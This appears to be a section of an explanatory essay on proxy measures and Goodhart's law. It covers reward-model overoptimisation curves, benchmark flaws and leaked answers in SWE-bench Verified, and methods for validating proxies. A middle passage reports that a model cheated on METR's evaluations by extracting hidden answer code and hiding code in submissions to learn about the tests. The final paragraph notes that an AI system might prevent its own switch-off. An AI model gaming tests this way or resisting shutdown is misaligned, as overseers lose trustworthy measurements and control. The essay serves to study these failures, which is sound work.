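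They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, repeated training changes the language model itself so that it writes higher-scoring answers. In both cases, they measured the distance from the original model as $d = \sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the new answers and the old. The gold score rose at first and later fell, following

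$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimisation helps at the start, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone. We can convert $d$ into a number of answers, because

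$$D = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table uses made-up values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table. But most of the benefit comes from the first few answers, and the later decline is slow. Choosing from 16 answers would give nine-tenths of the maximum gain with little risk of passing the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and would disappear at about 2.7 times that distance.

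Gao and colleagues tested one of these curves, the best-of-$n$ formula, on new data. They chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then ran a new experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. This is a harder test than fitting existing data, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many sets of data.

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, as did more training data, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The larger language model gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its original behaviour as the smaller model's. Penalising the language model for departing from its original behaviour stopped it from going as far, but didn't improve the gold score it reached at any given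 distance.

Ordinary noise like that in the university exam would only have slowed the rise in the gold score, not caused a decline. The decline must therefore come from a different kind of error or from another Goodhart mechanism.

The experiment measured how far one reward model drifts from another, which isn't quite the same as how far it drifts from people's judgments. The proxies and the gold model had the same basic design, so the gold model may have been easier to imitate than people would have been. A gold model also misses some flaws, so people might have objected to an answer long before its gold score fell.

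Later work found the same rise and fall in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with OpenAI's GPT-4 judging the answers in place of the gold model. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in $D$, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ curve, did about as well. So the evidence for a rise and fall is better than the evidence for either formula. Judges are known to favor longer answers, but correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

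Developers also can't use the curves to work out when to stop optimizing against a new reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. Anyone with a different dataset would still have to measure the target to find where it peaks.

### What counts as cheating?

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for a model raising its reward at the expense of what its developers wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews many examples. A model may write longer answers or agree with the user because people tended to prefer such answers in the training data. It may make up reasoning to go with a guessed answer, exploit the biases of a model that grades it, or rewrite the tests its program is supposed to pass.

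Developers often reward models through automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. A check of the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a careful proof, even though it may look harder to fool than a reward model. Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking in general to compressing many qualities into a single score. Their explanation covers why models can exploit such scores, but not how often a particular model will do so.

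METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into the problem while estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

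The estimated time horizon depended enormously on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and each measures something somewhat different. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, works for measuring how often the model does a task as instructed. But it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

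The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, so someone who saw only one of them could badly misjudge the model. METR relied on other evidence instead. Based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, it concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says that this didn't change its conclusions.)

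Copying a hidden answer looks deliberate, since it takes several steps that serve no other purpose. This differs from a slight preference for long answers, whether or not a language model has intentions. But METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed trait of the model.

### Broken questions and leaked answers

A benchmark can be unreliable even when no one cheats. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model is given a description of a fault and must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems from an earlier one and keeping those that seemed sound. It became a standard measure of progress, and OpenAI says it gave a strong signal at first.

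OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Many of the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one would reject any solution without a function named `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

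This is ordinary measurement error. It was there from the start and hardly affected comparisons between weak models, but it mattered more as models improved. A model that scores 50% fails 250 problems, and the 82 flawed ones can account for at most a third of those failures. The best score had reached 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures, and the flawed problems could account for most of them.

The audit probably didn't find every error. It covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it would have missed tests lenient enough to accept bad solutions. For the same reason, we can't assume that 59.4% of the other 362 problems are flawed too.

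The second fault, that models had already seen some of the problems, raised scores instead of lowering them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to test for this. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks. A company can cause this unintentionally, because the problems and their solutions come from public projects that many AI developers train on. That training can raise a model's score without improving its general coding ability to match.

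GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't clearly specify. While working on it, the model recalled that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the benchmark's top score had risen in the previous six months. The model may have guessed some of them, but exposure during training could also have helped it with problems outside this set.

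OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed". This is worse than what happened with ImageNet, where accuracy fell on the new test but the ranking of classifiers hardly changed. The flawed tests alone might have left the ranking of programming models mostly intact, since they make problems harder for every model. But leaked answers help some models more than others, so a model could outrank one that is better at programming because its training data included more of the solutions.

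## How can a proxy be checked and protected before it is used in a new domain?

Companies reported scores on SWE-bench Verified for well over a year before OpenAI published its audit. Anyone about to use a proxy in a new domain would like to find its faults sooner, but usually can't observe the target there yet. However, they often have data from several old domains where someone measured both the proxy and the target.

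### Treating an old domain as new

Leave-one-domain-out testing checks a proxy on domains it wasn't trained on. Suppose a company sells software that judges how well pupils understand what they read, and has data from six school districts. The company trains the software on five districts, tests it on the sixth, and repeats this until it has held back each district once. The average of the six results estimates how well the software would do in a seventh district. If the company instead mixed all the pupils together, trained the software on 80% of them and tested it on the rest, the test pupils would come from the same districts as the training pupils, so any quirk of those districts that helped the software in training would also help it in the test.

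The two tests can give very different results. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that image classifiers with high accuracy on fresh pictures from their training domains often did poorly in a new one. It attributes this largely to misleading cues that the fresh pictures share with the training pictures.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, point out that leave-one-domain-out testing assumes the old and new domains are all drawn from one larger collection of domains. If all six districts teach in English, the company learns little from the test about a district that teaches in Welsh. The average can also hide a poor result in one district. If the software is right about 90%, 89%, 91%, 88%, 90% and 62% of pupils in the six districts, its average is 85%, but the company should find out what is unusual about the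 last district before selling the software to a seventh.

The test becomes less trustworthy each time someone uses it to choose between versions. A company that tries fifty versions and keeps the one with the best average has selected partly for luck, as the university did with its exam. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers who choose a model by its results in the test domain say so and limit how often they check those results. In their own experiments, they allowed 20 checks per method.

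Having many pupils doesn't make up for having few districts. Darmon and colleagues treat comparisons across fewer than five domains as unreliable. They consider estimates of the average relation fairly stable with ten or more domains, but recommend making extra allowance for uncertainty when there are up to about thirty.

In one of their case studies, a team at Meta wanted to know how experiments affected customers' failure to pay, which takes more than 60 days to show up. The proxy was a model that predicted the eventual outcome immediately. The researchers compared the two in 27 tests from 22 past experiments. The proxy's estimated effect had the right sign in 23 of the 27. But when they held back each test and predicted its result from the others, the average error was about twice the typical standard error of a test. They therefore approved the proxy for deciding whether an effect was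 positive or negative, but not for measuring its size. (Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality.)

### Widening the interval

If a proxy passes such a test only roughly, we can allow for its past errors. The formula that Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues use to adjust a confidence interval needs two numbers, the proxy's average past error $\rho$ and the standard deviation $\gamma$ of that error across domains. Let $d_k$ be the proxy's estimate minus the direct estimate of the target in past domain $k$, let $s_k$ be the standard error of that gap, and let $m$ be the number of past domains. Then

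$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{m}\sum_k d_k \qquad\qquad \hat\gamma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_k (d_k - \hat\rho)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_k s_k^2$$

The second formula subtracts the sampling error because the gaps would vary somewhat by chance even if the proxy were equally biased everywhere. If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

For example, suppose that in five past experiments the proxy's estimate was too high by −0.8, 0, 1.0, 2.0 and 2.8, and that each gap has a standard error of 0.5. The average gap is 1.0. The gaps vary with a standard deviation of 1.3, and removing the sampling error leaves

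$$\hat\gamma = \sqrt{1.3^2 - 0.5^2} = 1.2$$

In a new experiment, the proxy gives an estimate of 5.0 with a standard error of 0.5. The usual 95% interval is about 4.0 to 6.0. The adjusted interval is

$$5.0 - 1.0 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.2^2} = 4.0 \pm 2.5$$

or about 1.5 to 6.5. If the programme is worth its cost only when the effect is at least 3, the usual interval would justify going ahead, but the adjusted one would not.

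Five experiments are too few to determine $\rho$ and $\gamma$ well. Without the experiment that had the largest gap, the average error would be 0.55 and the spread about 0.93, and the interval would run from 2.4 to 6.5. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues account for this uncertainty by drawing many random sets of the past domains, with some repeated and some left out, and recalculating $\rho$ and $\gamma$ for each set. The final interval reflects how much the two values vary across sets.

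They tested the method on two real datasets. The first contained comments on online articles from 25 publications. The target was the share of comments that people had labelled toxic, and the proxy was a text classifier's estimate of that share. The second contained experiments with known long-term results, and the proxy was a model's early prediction. They held back one publication or experiment at a time and checked whether the proxy's 95% interval overlapped the interval from the target.

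| Data | Method | Intervals that overlap | Width compared with measuring the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Proxy alone | 64% | 0.5 |
| Comments | Adjusted | 96% | 1.3 |
| Experiments | Proxy alone | 68% | 1.2 |
| Experiments | Adjusted | 100% | 2.9 |

The unadjusted intervals overlapped only 64% of the time, so they were clearly too narrow. But overlap is an easier test than containing the true value. For example, intervals of 4 to 6 and 5.9 to 10 overlap even if the true value is 8. If two 95% intervals are both correct, have similar widths and come from independent data, they will overlap more than 99% of the time. The 64% should therefore be compared with 99% rather than 95%, and the adjusted intervals' 96% overlap doesn't show that they contain the true value 95% of the time.

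The adjusted intervals were also wider than the intervals from measuring the target directly. That may be acceptable when the target won't be available for years, but an interval nearly three times as wide will often be too wide to base a decision on. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't improve the proxy itself.

The method requires the new domain to resemble a draw from the old ones, so it can't correct for a change unlike anything in the record. Rewarding people for the proxy is often such a change. If a city had estimated the error in its rat counts before it began paying for tails, its estimate wouldn't have accounted for rat farms. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues describe a way to give recent domains more weight, which can help when the relation drifts gradually but leaves fewer domains to learn from.

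### A few labels from the new domain

The surrogate index needed its comparability assumption because the long-term results came from other places. A small random sample from the new domain, in which someone measures the target directly, removes the need for any such assumption. The proxy can still help, because it is available for everyone. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It takes the proxy's average over the whole population and corrects it by the proxy's average error in the labelled sample:

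$$\hat\theta = \bar{F}_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}} - \bar{F}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the proxy and $Y$ is the target.

Suppose the software classifies 40% of the 10,000 pupils in a new district as weak readers. Teachers then assess 100 pupils chosen at random from the district and judge 34 of them to be weak readers, while the software classifies 42 of the same 100 as weak. The software seems to overestimate the share of weak readers by eight percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the district is 32%.

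The assessments alone would have given 34%, with a standard error of 4.7 points. If the teachers and the software disagree about 12 of the 100 pupils, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Without the software, the teachers would have needed to assess nearly 200 pupils to get the same precision. The correction works however biased the software is, because it measures the bias in the district where the software will be used.

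But a poor proxy can make the estimate noisier than the labels alone. PPI++, a later version of the method, multiplies the proxy's contribution by a weight calculated from how closely the proxy and target agree in the labelled sample. The PPI++ paper said this would always improve on using the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this guarantee holds only as the number of labels becomes large. With few labels, the weight is a noisy guess. If the proxy is worthless, the right weight is zero, but the weight calculated from a small sample will almost always be some other number, which adds noise to the estimate.

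For normally distributed data and a very large unlabelled population, they prove that the method beats the labels alone only if the correlation between proxy and target exceeds

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels. With 102 labels the correlation must be above 0.1, and with 18 it must be above 0.25. This version of the method uses the same labels to choose the weight and to make the estimate. In general that can bias the estimate and make the confidence interval too narrow. We can avoid both problems by choosing the weight on one half of the labels, making the estimate on the other half, and then swapping the halves. The correlation must then exceed $1/\sqrt{n/2 - 2}$, which is about 0.38 for 18 labels.

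The thresholds are low, and any proxy worth considering should pass them once there are a hundred labels. It is harder to judge a proxy from only a dozen. Mani and colleagues recommend estimating in advance the range in which the proxy's accuracy is likely to fall, then calculating which method does best across that range. In one of their examples, no method was best across the whole range with 20 labels, but PPI++ was with 50.

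The labelled sample must also be representative. Darmon and colleagues describe estimating what share of accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had labelled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but these came from a review queue with a much higher share of suspicious accounts than the platform as a whole. In the labelled sample, 31.9% were scams. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the whole platform, the estimate fell to 3.0%. Prediction-powered inference without this reweighting gave 10.7% for one of the proxies, because it applied a correction based on the proxy's errors among suspicious accounts to all accounts.

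Even the 3.0% estimate was uncertain, because a few accounts with very large weights dominated the calculation. On the reweighted data, the best of three candidate proxies caught only 31.6% of scams, and the team rejected all three. A random sample of 200 accounts might have been more useful for some purposes than the 42,000, although it would probably have contained only about six scams if the 3.0% estimate is right.

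Labelling a random sample is better for checking an average than for finding rare failures. If one pupil in a thousand reads braille, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of including none of them. Someone who knows that such pupils exist should test the software on them separately.

### Using several measures

When nobody can measure the target, several proxies can partly check each other. In the exam example, the best scorer among 100 applicants had an expected ability of about 1.8, compared with 2.5 for the most able applicant. If the university instead averages four exams with independent luck, the top scorer's expected ability rises to 2.2. But if all four exams share half of the variation due to luck, perhaps because some applicants had a coach who knew the format, it rises only to 2.0. Even with a thousand such exams, it would stay below 2.1. Averaging doesn't remove errors that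 the proxies share, which is also why Chang's mutual grounding works better for methods that rely on different physical processes.

Proxies can also be combined without averaging them. In machine learning, Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that using several reward models together reduces the kind of decline that Gao and colleagues had measured. One cautious rule is to judge an answer by the lowest score any of the models gives it. A bad answer then gets a high score only if every model overrates it, which is less likely if they make different mistakes.

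Neth objects that a set of proxies can still leave out something that matters if nobody can measure it. A website's operators may insist on progress in revenue, engagement and content diversity and still harm users' well-being. Adding a fourth measure would help only if someone had thought of well-being and knew how to measure it.

Another protection is to keep one measure that nobody gains from improving. Without a federal test for comparison, Kentucky officials might have mistaken the whole gain on the state test for learning. Such a comparison is most informative if it starts before the rewards do, because it then shows how much the two measures differed without them.

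An audit can use a small random sample. Officials in Hanoi could have set the same number of traps on a few randomly chosen streets before and after they offered the reward for rat tails. If the traps had caught as many rats as before while people turned in more and more tails, that would have suggested a problem with using tails to measure progress.

Acting on an audit's results gives people a reason to manipulate the audit. If Kentucky had begun to penalise schools for a large gap between the two tests, teachers would have had a reason to prepare children for the federal test too. Testing random schools at short notice with unpublished questions would slow this down. An audit can also use the wrong standard, so a gap justifies an investigation but does not prove cheating.

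### Learning only what stays the same

A classifier could also avoid relations that are likely to break. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for features whose relation to the target is the same in every training domain. It describes each case by some features $\phi$ and applies a rule $w$ to them. The same rule must be the best one for those features in each domain $e$:

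$$w \in \arg\min_{w'} \text{error}_e(w' \circ \phi) \quad \text{for every } e$$

Suppose a classifier has to identify an object from its shape and colour. Shape indicates the right label 85% of the time in both training domains, while colour does so 98% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it would rely on colour, which is more accurate in both domains. But a classifier that uses colour should be 98% confident in one domain and 90% in the other, so no single rule that uses colour is best for both. Invariant risk minimisation would therefore drop colour and keep shape, which protects the classifier if colour becomes misleading in a new domain.

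The method can't help if colour is 94% accurate in both training domains, because colour then looks as stable as shape. The method can also reduce accuracy unnecessarily, by nine percentage points if colour is still 94% accurate in the new domain.

Results on real images have been disappointing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared invariant risk minimisation and seven other special methods with ordinary training on seven image collections, each covering several domains. They trained 45,900 networks, giving every method the same network designs and the same number of attempts to find good settings. They concluded that ordinary training, carefully done, matched or beat the special methods. On a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy on the held-back domain, compared with 84.5% for the best previously published result. Part of that improvement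 came from a larger network and from training on randomly cropped and recoloured pictures, which supports their point that earlier papers had credited special methods with gains that had other causes.

Their comparison doesn't show that stable relations are useless. Only one of the seven image sets, made of coloured digits, deliberately changed how a feature related to the label. In the others, mostly the look of the pictures changed between domains, and tests that don't expose shortcuts can show little of the benefit of avoiding them.

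Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that even in a simple linear setting, invariant risk minimisation can fail unless there are more training domains than misleading features. Someone with X-rays from four hospitals and a hundred possible cues in them can't expect the data to rule out all the misleading ones. Choosing domains that are known to differ in a suspected cue seems more promising, as researchers did when they moved the coin in some of CoinRun's training levels.

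### Asking about cases where the rules disagree

We can look for several rules that fit the training labels instead of looking for the one right rule. Suppose a classifier learns to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays, but many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat it. "Has a collapsed lung" and "has a chest drain" may then fit the labels almost equally well. The second rule is useless because it finds only patients a doctor has already diagnosed.

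Researchers can train two classifiers together, rewarding them for fitting the old labels and for disagreeing about new, unlabelled cases. In its simplest form, the training minimises

$$\text{error}_{\text{old}}(f_1) + \text{error}_{\text{old}}(f_2) - \mu\, P_{\text{new}}(f_1 \ne f_2)$$

where $\mu$ determines how much disagreement is worth. If the new X-rays include untreated patients, one classifier may come to detect the lung and the other the drain. A doctor can then look at a few X-rays on which they disagree and say which classifier is right.

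This can take very little of the doctor's time. When two rules disagree about a case, one clear answer may be enough to rule one of them out. For example, the network that learned to tell stars from moons could have been using shape, position or size. A large moon in a corner where stars used to appear would be a moon by its shape but a star by its position and size. If a person calls it a moon, that rules out position and size and leaves only shape.

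The method finds only rival classifiers that differ on the available cases. If every new X-ray also shows a drain, the images provide no basis for separating a classifier that relies on the drain from one that doesn't. The two classifiers may instead differ over something irrelevant, such as the brightness of the picture, because countless rules fit the old labels. The method also requires a person to understand the question. An X-ray is easy to show to a doctor, but the rival goals of a system that plans far ahead may be much harder to display.

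*Concept Extrapolation*, a collection of posts, describes extending a concept safely to new situations as a skill that people have only to a certain degree. Sometimes the person has no settled answer, as with the child who pronounces Latin without understanding it. If someone has to act before deciding, one option is to aim for a compromise between the rival goals. Suppose a school has ten hours to divide between pronunciation and comprehension, and skill in each is proportional to the hours spent on it. Maximising the sum of the two skills would allow the school to spend all ten hours on either. Maximising the sum of their logarithms,

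$$\log a + \log b$$

leads it to spend five hours on each, because the logarithm falls without limit as either skill approaches zero. Half the time may turn out to be wasted, but the school has avoided spending all of it on the wrong goal.

### Declining to answer

A classifier can also pass unfamiliar cases to a person. It might do so when a case is far from anything in its training data, or when several classifiers that agree on the old cases disagree about this one.

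Suppose the reading software correctly judges 95% of pupils who resemble those in its training data and 60% of those who don't, and that 30% of pupils in a new district are unfamiliar in this way. If it judges everyone, it is correct for 84.5% of them. Now suppose it can flag 80% of the unfamiliar pupils, but also wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. If teachers assess all the flagged pupils themselves, the software is correct for about 92% of the rest, and the teachers have just over a quarter of all pupils to assess.

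Declining to answer unfamiliar cases helps only if they look unfamiliar. Someone who records only fins and body shape would see nothing unfamiliar in a whale. The nursing home residents whose other medicine blocked the drug might have been typical of the trial in age, so their doctor would have had no reason to hesitate. Declining to answer therefore protects better against new combinations of the recorded features than against a change in what those features mean. It may also shift the burden onto unusual people, who would wait longer for an answer.

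People can also reject a whole proxy. In two of the six applications that Darmon and colleagues describe, the teams rejected every candidate, including one that would have supplied training data for another model. Darmon and colleagues found that the main benefit of checking was often that it kept bad proxies out of use. It is hard to say how many of the rejected proxies would have caused real damage, since nobody used them.

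### Changing the proxy

These protections may not last once someone optimises the proxy hard, so another idea is to replace the proxy before it fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell developed a version of this with a guarantee. At each moment, they consider how much value spending slightly more resources on each feature would add. The proxy then covers only the features where this would add the most and the least value, and the other features stay fixed.

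Their website started with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being. The first proxy could be revenue plus diversity. With the other two features fixed, this proxy is highest when both of its features are 5. The designers then switch to engagement plus well-being, which also peaks when both are 5. This brings the total value to 20, the highest possible. When the designers used only revenue plus engagement as the proxy, the total ended at about 14.1.

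Neth thinks this relies on knowing too much. The designers must be able to measure every feature, since any of them may need to go into the proxy. They must also know how much each feature adds to overall value, but they wanted a proxy because they couldn't measure that. They then have to hold the remaining features constant, which is difficult if they can't measure them. The proof also requires compactness, the condition Neth rejects.

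These objections to the guarantee are convincing, but Neth accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes help. It may help because people need time to learn how to raise a new measure, which the model leaves out. In the school district Koretz and colleagues studied, scores took up to four years to recover after the district introduced a new test. The new test was probably most informative in its first year or two. But a district that changed its test every two years would find it hard to tell whether its schools were improving.

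Neth also defends people who propose a harder test of intelligence after a machine passes the old one, which critics call moving the goalposts. If a machine can pass a test without general intelligence, the test was an imperfect proxy and should be replaced. Proposing a new test is fair as long as they can say what the old one missed. Someone could protect any opinion by rejecting every test after seeing the result, so it helps to state beforehand what a pass would show.

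### Stopping early

Neth considers a strategy of optimising the best available proxy, stopping when true value starts to fall, and then looking for a better proxy. People using this strategy need to be able to tell whether true value is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure it exactly or know what each feature contributes to it. Stopping early may also sacrifice little of the gain if most of it comes at the start, as in best-of-$n$ sampling.

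This strategy doesn't guarantee the best result. Value may also fall as soon as optimisation begins, and then stopping only limits the damage. Neth's main objection is that people often can't tell whether value is rising or falling. If value depends on things they can't measure, they may not notice a decline. The harm may also take years to appear. A school that drops science to make time for reading may not see the results until its pupils reach university.

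Random variation makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose the target truly rises by 1 point each quarter, but each quarterly measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 2. The second measurement then has a 36% chance of being lower than the first, so someone who stops at the first fall may give up a useful programme. Waiting for several falls in a row reduces this risk but allows more damage when the decline is real.

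Even a real decline may have another cause. An epidemic that closes schools might make reading worse even while the programme that rewards reading speed does some good. Neth leaves this problem open. Where there are many schools, leaving a random selection of them out of the programme partly solves it. If reading declines equally in both groups, the programme probably isn't the cause. This doesn't work for a policy that applies to everyone at once, such as a change in a country's interest rate.

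People also need to be able to stop using a proxy that fails. Neth notes that institutions may have legal or other reasons to keep using a failing measure, and that an AI system might prevent people from switching it off. He still thinks that ensuring an AI system can be switched off is probably easier than constructing the ideal proxy for every situation. A school district can make stopping easier by agreeing on an end date and an independent measure before it offers the first reward, when nobody's pay depends on continuing.
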